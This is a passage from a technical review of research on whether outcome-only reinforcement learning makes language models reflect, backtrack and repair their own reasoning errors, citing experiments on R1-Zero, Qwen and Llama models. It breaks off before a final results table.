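Earlier critics had pointed out that the base models used in small-scale imitations of R1-Zero already wrote things like "let me check". Liu and colleagues tested whether this was also true of DeepSeek-V3-Base and five smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They sampled eight answers to each of the 500 MATH problems and searched them for a short list of phrases that suggest reflection, such as "recheck" and "think again". They left out "wait" because it produced too many false hits. They also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether the answers showed reflection. A problem counted only if both methods found reflection in at least one of the eight answers.

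Nearly all the base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, reflected on some problems. In one example, DeepSeek-V3-Base muddled its reasoning about Pascal's triangle, wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and produced a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. In another, it found that an equation had no valid solution and went back to look for an error. These two examples resemble the beginnings of error recovery, before any reinforcement learning. A third is weaker evidence, because the model wrote "Aha!" on spotting a useful identity but didn't check anything.

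Reflection was more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in its base model, so training still had an effect. The audit implies that training made an existing behaviour more frequent rather than producing a new one. Counting a problem if any of eight answers contains reflection is also a poor measure of how often the base model reflects in a single answer, which is what matters for learning.

Liu and colleagues also sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero to each question on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries, then compared the answers that included reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. A model may reflect mostly when its reasoning is already going wrong, so this comparison doesn't measure whether reflection repairs errors, but it does show that more reflection needn't mean more correct answers.

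The base model likely learned to reflect from its training text. According to the supplement, DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as large amounts of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-AI says the model had seen a substantial volume of reasoning traces. It says it did not deliberately add synthetic data. The text's cutoff was July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, so the answers must have come from earlier systems.

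To test whether the gains required exposure to traces from o1-style models, DeepSeek-AI ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on such traces. It is weaker evidence that the training created error recovery, because the scores measure only accuracy, and the model's math-heavy pretraining data already included many examples of people checking their work.

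### Growth in other models

Replications differ on whether the change is sudden. In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 synthetic logic puzzles and saw reflective language increase gradually, without an "aha moment". In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) saw a marked shift at around step 30 of 250, when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began to write much longer and more accurate answers to number puzzles.

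A behaviour's sudden appearance is poor evidence that training created it. Wei and Kim's gradient implies that if a behaviour starts out very rare, its frequency will stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, even if the behaviour is equally useful throughout, so its graph will look like emergence.

The growth in response length is ambiguous too. Common implementations of GRPO divide each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in an answer of 1,000. Training thus discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without this division and the division by the standard deviation. The model trained without them performed as well, but its responses stopped growing once the reward levelled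 off, and its wrong answers were much shorter. They found the same length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected.

The length bias probably doesn't explain everything that happened in R1-Zero. Among correct answers, it favours shorter ones, yet R1-Zero's correct answers became eight times as long. The GRPO formula Guo and colleagues published also doesn't divide by length, although their code may not have matched it. For smaller replications, the bias is a good reason not to treat longer answers as a sign of reflection.

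DeepSeek-AI first tried outcome-only training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek-AI concluded that this kind of training needs a large base model. But DeepSeek-AI also succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, so size isn't the only factor.

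Llama models have been the usual counterexample because they tend to gain little from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with the corrected algorithm and raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks only from 3.3% to 6.8%. When the model first had extra pretraining on mathematical text, the same training raised its average from 6.0% to 14.8%. After further pretraining on questions joined to their solutions, the model scored almost zero before reinforcement learning and 20.7% afterward, so its starting score was a poor predictor of what it could learn.

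*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs* (Ye et al., 2025) reports that backtracking and verification did emerge in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, its method, reinforcement learning via self-play (RLSP), adds a reward for exploration, which in its simplest form encourages the model to write more intermediate steps. The starting model was also larger than Llama-3.2-3B and had already been instruction-tuned. The result shows that Llama models can acquire these habits, but not that an outcome reward alone can produce them.

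### What the starting model must supply

Comparisons between model families leave too many differences uncontrolled. Gandhi and colleagues also changed the starting model's behavior while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

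Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of proximal policy optimisation, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. GPT-4o-mini labelled four behaviours in their traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and it verified and backtracked more as its score rose. Llama did little of either throughout training. Even Llama-3.1-70B, more than twenty times as large, rarely backtracked.

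Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five sets of traces contained backtracking, either alone or with other behaviours. Two control sets contained no reasoning. One had empty traces, and the other had placeholder tokens matching the length of the real traces. After reinforcement learning, Llama models fine-tuned on backtracking improved greatly and matched or exceeded Qwen. Those fine-tuned on the controls stayed at about 30–35%, so extra tokens alone weren't enough. Fine-tuning on empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviours.

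In another version, the traces displayed the right behaviours but all reached wrong answers. Llama did just as well after this priming as after priming with correct solutions. Apparently it first needed to be able to check its work and change course, and the outcome reward could then reinforce the checks and changes that led to correct answers. When the priming included all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification while the other two declined, so it was selecting among behaviours the model already had.

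Every set of real traces included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification alone would have been enough or whether Llama needed backtracking in particular. It also tested only two models, each with 3 billion parameters, on one game. Gandhi and colleagues partly addressed the reliance on one game by putting the behaviours into more general text. They selected documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and had a language model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. One set was rich in the four behaviours, the other had few of them, and each contained 8.3 million tokens. Llama pretrained further on the rich set improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning on Countdown, while Llama pretrained on the other set improved little.

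Counting words like "wait" and "check" can understate how often a model recovers from errors. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still abandoning failed attempts, but the count of those words would have fallen.

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much backtracking the starting model needs. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on eight kinds of puzzle without a warm start, giving 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. Accuracy improved on most of the puzzles, but the model usually went straight to an answer without backtracking. The exception was Countdown, where the model did backtrack but tended to redo the whole calculation, detecting errors without locating them.

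On Sudoku, the training failed. The reward stayed at 0.1, the reward for a correctly formatted wrong answer. The untrained model had solved none of the test puzzles, so training presumably had almost no successes to reinforce. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct traces helped on most of the other puzzle types, but it was impossible on Sudoku because the model had no correct traces.

Cai and colleagues therefore used search programs to write traces with a chosen number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the trace enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid decision point, and takes the correct path. They fine-tuned three models on these traces, gave them the same kind of reinforcement learning, and measured the percentage of puzzles solved:

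| Puzzle | Model | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc 1D | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
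| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the warm start. Arc 1D, in which the solver infers a rule that transforms a row of numbers, needed none. Countdown worked best with one backtrack, a result they also found in a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B. Sudoku needed five or ten backtracks.

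The Countdown result is convincing because it holds for all four models and the differences are large. The general rule is less certain. It rests on only three puzzles, and the untrained Qwen2.5-3B solved 1.8% of the Arc 1D problems and 0.4% of the Countdown ones, which is weak evidence that Arc 1D is much easier. The same model's Sudoku scores go from 14.4% to zero, up to 28.9% and back to zero, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth effect of backtracking. Traces without any backtracking also raised Sudoku accuracy to about 10–14%, when reinforcement learning alone had achieved nothing, so part of what the warm start taught was how to solve a Sudoku.

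As Gandhi and colleagues had found, traces with wrong answers often worked about as well as correct ones. But when Cai and colleagues shuffled the best traces so that each question was paired with the reasoning for a different one, reinforcement learning made almost no progress. The model can learn from a failed attempt at the same problem, but the outward form of backtracking isn't enough.

These experiments fit the theory better than the phrase "emergent reflection" does. In Wei and Kim's graph model, the untrained searcher already turns back often, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. Wei and Kim cite experimental work showing that models able to backtrack gain a great deal from reinforcement learning, which they regard as consistent with their theorem.

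### Does training widen what a model can solve?

A related dispute concerns whole solutions. It turns on a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a particular problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The model's score is the average over problems. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, it measures the share of problems the model can solve if it gets many tries and someone picks out the right answer.

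*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that base models catch up with their trained versions on pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, when *k* is large. The paper concluded that the training makes existing solutions more likely and doesn't add new ones. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Its accuracy is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99.4%. Suppose training then produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Training has raised accuracy to 60% and lowered pass@256 to 60%.

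In reply, some researchers questioned the measure. When answers are short numbers, a model given 256 attempts has many chances to reach the right one through bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and found that, by this standard, training did extend what models could solve. Others questioned whether the models had been trained for long enough. *ProRL* (2025) reports that after much longer reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some tasks that its starting model failed on every attempt. But that starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the result concerns what training can add to a model that already reflects.

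Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, accepts that trained models can end up solving fewer distinct problems and explains that the losses are concentrated in problems the base model rarely solves. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but only a 15% chance in a GRPO group of 16 rollouts. Most groups for that problem therefore contain no success and produce no update, so the rare solution isn't reinforced while updates from other problems keep changing the model.

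Zhou's remedy trains the model normally on problems for which the base model provides enough correct answers, and keeps it close to its original behaviour on the risky ones. Over three training runs, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage at large *k* compared with ordinary GRPO. If this result holds more widely, the shrinkage comes from applying the same pressure to every problem, and rewarding answers doesn't inevitably cause it. However, the remedy preserves the base model's rare solutions, which is different from discovering new ones.

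The Sudoku experiment is a clearer case of widening. Qwen2.5-3B solved no test puzzles at first and 28.9% by the end, but it needed the warm start as well as the reward to improve.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their finding doesn't settle whether outcome rewards teach error recovery. A base model that solves a problem in 10% of short attempts, for example, has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight separate attempts, but something outside the model has to identify the correct answer. If training taught the model to make up to eight such attempts within one trace, reject the failures and stop at the right answer, its accuracy would rise from 10% to 57%. It would have learned to recover from errors, even though every solution it found was already within the base model's reach. A comparison at large *k* would miss this change, because both models would almost certainly solve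 the problem at least once.

A fair test of what training adds would therefore give the base model as many tokens as the trained one uses. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests two of the proposed explanations this way, intervening on the base model of a single trained model as it works on hard competition problems. Its conclusion is in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". On this view, reinforcement learning adds something beyond extra attempts, but only at a few points in the reasoning.

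## Does the self-checking that appears after training repair errors?

Training on final answers makes many models write more checks and restarts, at least if they wrote some before training. These don't necessarily repair errors, because a model can check a wrong answer and approve it. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which a model counts the ways to shelve three maths books and five English books with each subject kept together. The model writes "Wait", reconsiders where the maths books can go, calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, and confirms the result. The correct count is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, because the maths books can only go at either end of the shelf.

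Researchers have measured repair in three ways:

- They compare the first candidate answer in a trace with the last. If the first is wrong and the last is right, the model repaired an error in between.
- They compare the accuracy of traces that contain a change of strategy with the accuracy of traces that don't.
- They insert an error into a partly written solution, let the model continue, and see whether it still reaches the right answer.

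Comparing answers would detect the repair from 398 to 408 in the multiplication example, but not a correction of 58 to 68 made before the model added anything up. Comparing traces mixes the effect of changing strategy with the effects of whatever prompted the change, such as a hard problem or an attempt that was already failing. Inserting an error avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which attempts contain the error, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one the model makes itself.

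### First answers and last answers

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, applied the answer comparison to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics collections. A language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and a program checked each candidate against the answer key. People reviewed 426 of the marked candidates and accepted 94%.

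Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is corrective if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and confirmatory if it repeats the previous answer, whether right or wrong. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

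These percentages show that most checking is redundant, but they don't measure how well the models repair errors. Most first answers were already right, which left nothing for a reflection to correct. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, averaged 6.34 candidate answers per solution on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, so 100 solutions contained about 534 reflections after the first answer. The first answer was wrong in 4.8% of solutions. Even if the model had corrected every wrong first answer at the first opportunity, under 1% of its reflections would have been corrective.

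A more informative figure is the share of wrong first answers that the model went on to repair. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues report allow a net estimate, in which correct answers that the model later spoiled cancel out some of the repairs:

| Model | Problems | First answer right (%) | Last answer right (%) | Wrong first answers repaired, net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 67 |
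| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | OlympiadBench | 78.4 | 82.6 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67 |
| Qwen3-8B | OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9 |

Both models repaired about two thirds of their wrong first answers on MATH-500 but few on the AIME. In some of the AIME failures, the model may have been unable to solve the problem at all, so noticing its error would not have led it to a correct answer.

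Kang and colleagues also cut reflections off to test more directly what they contribute. They trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it had stated a candidate answer. This reduced token use by 30% on average and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. On MATH-500, it reduced token use by 49% but raised the error rate from 2.6% to 5.6%, so the reflections had been preventing about half of the errors that would otherwise have occurred.

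Some checks merely affirm what the model has just written. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that models tend to give the opening word of such a check a lower probability than the opening word of other checks, so they blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. Across five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, outputs became 8% to 19% shorter with almost no change in accuracy.

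### Repairs that come before any answer

The comparison of answers leaves out every repair that a model makes before its first candidate. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first candidate and 3,558 after it. Kang and colleagues treat everything before the first candidate as forward reasoning, although it is long enough to contain many errors and corrections. This might also help explain a pattern they call counterintuitive, that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. On a long problem, a model may do most of its checking on intermediate steps, which this method doesn't cover.

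The omission matters most for Kang and colleagues' comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflections by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first attempt. But their measurement can't show whether first answers improved because the model made fewer errors or because it repaired more of them before answering. Both models had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they already reflected before reinforcement learning.

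A fine-tuning experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the same limitation. Kang and colleagues took correct traces in which the answer appeared more than six times and made six datasets by cutting them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each dataset contained 28 million tokens, so those with longer traces covered fewer problems. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflections for 0.3. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later reflections for 1.15.

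They then tested whether training on examples of correction teaches a model to correct its own errors. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one and another in which every candidate answer was right. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100%. After training, the chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed at 5% to 6% in the Llama model and around 4% in the Qwen model, with no upward trend as the share of corrective traces rose.

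In *First Try Matters*, adding late corrections to confirmatory traces didn't help. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, whose agents made fewer errors after fine-tuning on demonstrations with mistakes and repairs. But their comparison group saw only error-free demonstrations, whereas the confirmatory traces already contain a great deal of checking and may contain repairs before the first answer. The result therefore doesn't show that models can't learn repair from examples.

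### Traces with and without a change of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for repairs throughout the trace and throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for up to 1,000 steps on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics for 500 steps. At regular checkpoints they sampled eight attempts per problem at each of four temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. The result was more than a million traces.

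A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had a phrase such as "wait" or "this fails because" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its approach. By this test, 6.3% of traces contained a shift. Shifts became neither more common nor more useful with training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.6% of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.4% of traces without one.

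Most of that last gap comes from pooling the three tasks. About 83% of this model's shifts occurred on Rush Hour, where it solved almost nothing with or without them. On MATH-500, its accuracy was 14% with a shift and 33% without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. Problem difficulty therefore explains a good part of the gap, since both shifts and failures are more common on hard problems. In the same comparison, the gap was about 8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

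Even two attempts at the same problem aren't equivalent, because a model tends to change strategy when an attempt is going badly. Comparing them can therefore hide the benefit of repair. In the 100-rollout example, 10 of the 25 rollouts with a repair attempt succeed, as do 30 of the other 75, so accuracy is 40% in both groups. The comparison shows no benefit, although attempting a repair raised the chance of success after an error from zero to 40%. If only five repairs had succeeded, accuracy would have been 20% with a repair attempt and 40% without, even though attempting a repair after an error would still have been better than continuing without one.

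So the negative gaps rule out the idea that a shift in strategy is a good sign that the answer will be right, though they don't show that shifts cause failure.

The experiment is also a weak test of what longer training can do. On MATH-500, training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 31% to 35%, and the larger models gained 5 and 8 points. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, "wait" became common only after step 8,000. The maths prompt capped answers at 750 tokens, which leaves little room to finish one approach, reject it and complete another. The instructions to the human annotators, whose labels were used to validate GPT-4o's, excluded small arithmetic fixes, so correcting 17 × 4 from 58 to 68 wouldn't have counted as a shift.

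d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the same analysis on the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their detailed results show shifts in about 5% of its MATH-500 traces, with accuracy around 20% when it shifted and 54% when it didn't, although their main text puts the shift rate at no more than 0.25%. An overall accuracy near 53% is itself a warning, since R1 normally solves more than 90% of these problems. The prompt or the length limit may have stopped it from working as it usually does. The judge also saw no more than 4,096 characters of each trace, and R1's traces are often much longer. These figures are poor evidence about large reasoning models.

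### Reconsidering on request

The same study contains a more favourable result. After each attempt, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model again with an added cue to reconsider and think the problem through step by step. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose by 8.41 points. The other two models gave different results, and the counts of changed answers show why:

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Wrong answers that became right (%) | Right answers that became wrong (%) |
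|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 61.1 | 34 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 40.0 | 22 | 37 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that was right more than half the time would lose accuracy by reconsidering its answers. Only Qwen2.5-7B corrected wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than it spoiled right ones.

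The cue helped more when the model had been uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. This suggests part of the difficulty is deciding when to check. These models didn't reliably choose the right moments on their own, and they did better when told to reconsider at uncertain ones. But the experiment didn't include a second query without the cue, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempt rather than the prompt to reconsider.

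Stronger models can also struggle to fix an error that someone else points out. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write original trick questions with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. After an automatic check identified the invalid questions, the models explained what had gone wrong, wrote themselves advice, and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But replacing each failed question with a new one, at the same 23% success rate, would have raised the share to about 41%. In 81% of the failures that the researchers could categorise, the model later repeated the same kind of fault. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others.

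The model didn't have to detect the error here, so the weakness was in repairing it. The task also has many acceptable answers and several constraints, which makes it quite unlike the mathematics problems used in most outcome-only training.

### Errors inserted on purpose

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, then had Llama 3.1 405B introduce a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or a multiplication to a division. The original model then continued from the altered text as if it had written it. In a second version, every model continued from the same set of altered openings, written by another model. The percentages below are the shares of problems solved on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

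| Model | MATH-500, no error | Error in shared opening | Error in own opening | GSM8K, no error | Error in shared opening | Error in own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 59.0 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 88.0 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 85.5 | 50.8 | 61.6 | 95.2 | 24.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 96.4 | 46.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.1 | 53.8 | 54.0 | 95.1 | 39.0 | 41.8 |
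| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 89.3 |

QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, and the others are instruction-tuned models. When given the same openings on MATH-500, Llama and Qwen recovered about as often as QwQ. Silver and colleagues take results like this as a sign that training for reasoning amplifies an ability that strong models already have. This fits the evidence that base models reflect before any reinforcement learning.

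In the rest of the table, however, QwQ did better than Llama and Qwen when it continued from its own openings, by 8 to 9 points on MATH-500 and by more than 20 on GSM8K, although it has less than half as many parameters. Silver and colleagues noticed that QwQ's self-evaluation depended on the style of the text it was continuing, and often didn't start when the opening was in another model's style. QwQ had learned to recover, but this ability seems to have depended on a familiar writing style.

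DeepSeek-R1 recovered from nearly all the inserted errors. They lowered its score by 2 points on MATH-500 and 7 to 9 on GSM8K, while they typically halved the scores of the large instruction-tuned models on GSM8K. This is the strongest evidence here that a reasoning model can repair errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome reward. R1 is about nine times as large as Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned it on traces chosen partly for their reflection. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a useful comparison, since it shares R1's base model, but no provider let Silver and colleagues make it continue from altered text. They also couldn't guarantee that every provider passed the altered opening to the model as intended. If a provider had dropped it, the model would have appeared to recover almost perfectly.

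Inserted errors also differ from natural ones. Many contradict a number or phrase in the problem, so a model can find them by rereading the problem. When a model makes an error by itself, it has usually treated that step as plausible, and it may do so again when it checks. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they inserted may be unusually easy to correct, and that they didn't test recovery from a mistaken overall approach, which would require real backtracking.

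More recent studies of reasoning models report similar results. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that these models often give the correct final answer even after an inserted error has corrupted their written reasoning. If the written reasoning stays wrong but the answer is right, the repair doesn't appear in the text, so a search for phrases like "wait" would miss it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested whether models could locate mistakes in existing chains of reasoning. Reasoning models did better than ordinary models of similar and even larger size, and scored nearly perfectly on some tasks.

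### Learning to find errors from verdicts alone

A model may also carry information about an error without acting on it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations to tell correct traces from wrong ones. The probability that it ranked a random correct trace above a random wrong one reached 0.95, and 0.85 on a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet the models rated their confidence in their wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.87 for their correct ones. Yuan and colleagues could not use the internal signal to correct the errors. They argue that the signal is a symptom of a failing computation and that changing it doesn't redirect the computation.

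Outcome rewards can teach a model to put such judgements into words if the reward depends on whether the model judges a solution correctly. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a problem and someone else's solution. The model wrote out its thoughts, labelled each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward was 1 if the model was right about the final answer and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the step labels.

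Fan and colleagues then tested their models on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. After training on 3,200 solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model thus outscored a 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on step labels, which scored 78.3. When Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct output labels without writing out its thoughts first, its gain fell from 13.9 points to 0.7.

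The likely reason is that a rollout that finds the faulty step more often reaches the right verdict and earns the reward. Fan and colleagues support this with a bound on how much the thoughts must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

Here *Z* is the written thought, *Y* the true labels of the steps, *D* the true verdict, and *R* the model's internal state before it starts thinking. The left side is the information, in bits, that the thought adds about the step labels. The right side is the uncertainty about the verdict before thinking, minus a penalty for the model's rate of wrong verdicts, *P_e*, and minus any uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the step labels were known. If both verdicts are equally likely before thinking, the model's final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels determine the true verdict, the thought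 must carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits about the steps.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the model finds which step is wrong. A model could solve the problem itself, compare answers, and learn only that the solution contains an error somewhere, which also counts as information about the steps. Fan and colleagues saw something like this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose verdicts kept improving while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They attribute this pattern to a shortcut in which the model predicts that a solution is wrong without properly identifying the faulty step. A version of the same model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces improved on both measures, so the starting model matters here, as it does for backtracking.

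The link between correct steps and correct outcomes also matters. On records of agents using tools, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case no single step in the record is clearly wrong. Solutions that repair their own errors would also weaken the link, because they reach the right answer despite a wrong step.

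It also matters what the outcome reward is for. When Fan and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems, as is usual, its ProcessBench score went from 63.8 to 62.8. This counts against the claim in *Is PRM Necessary?* that learning to solve problems also teaches a model to judge steps. It isn't a strong test, because the training hardly improved problem-solving either, with accuracy rising by 2.5 points on one competition and falling by 3.1 on another. The model trained on verdicts became much better at finding errors but no better at solving problems. Its accuracy stayed at 53.3% on one competition and dropped from 36.4% to 31.8% on the other. Those scores should have gone up if getting better at finding errors in other people's solutions had helped the model repair its own.

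## Does paying for checks, corrections or correct steps raise accuracy?

Ma and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy from rewarding a model for checking and correcting its own attempts. They trained two copies of each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the same warm start and in the same format. One copy received rewards for every attempt and check, and the other received a reward for the final answer only.

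### Two rewards for one format

In an *S²R* trace, the model alternates between attempting the problem ("solve" actions) and checking its attempt ("verify" actions). It tries again if it judges the attempt wrong and stops if it judges the attempt right.

The warm start taught each model this format with 3,111 to 4,614 examples. Every example ended in a correct attempt, preceded by up to three failed ones from the model's own output. The training loss included the checks and the correct attempt but not the failed ones, so the model didn't learn to imitate its mistakes. The models then went through reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems.

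The process rule gave each attempt or check +1 if it was correct and −1 otherwise, then subtracted the average reward of all actions with the same history of earlier rewards. The outcome rule gave the whole trace +1 if its last attempt was right and −1 if it was wrong, then subtracted the average reward of the other rollouts on that problem.

In the trace, the model answers 398, notices the error and then answers 408. If 60% of first attempts are right, their average reward is 0.2, so the wrong first attempt has an advantage of −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. If 70% of the checks on wrong first attempts catch the error, the average reward for those checks is 0.4, and this check has an advantage of +0.6. If 30% of the retries succeed, their average reward is −0.4, and the answer 408 has an advantage of +1.4. An action's advantage excludes later rewards, so the wrong first attempt gets no credit for the correction.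 The outcome rule would give all three actions the same positive advantage.

The average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

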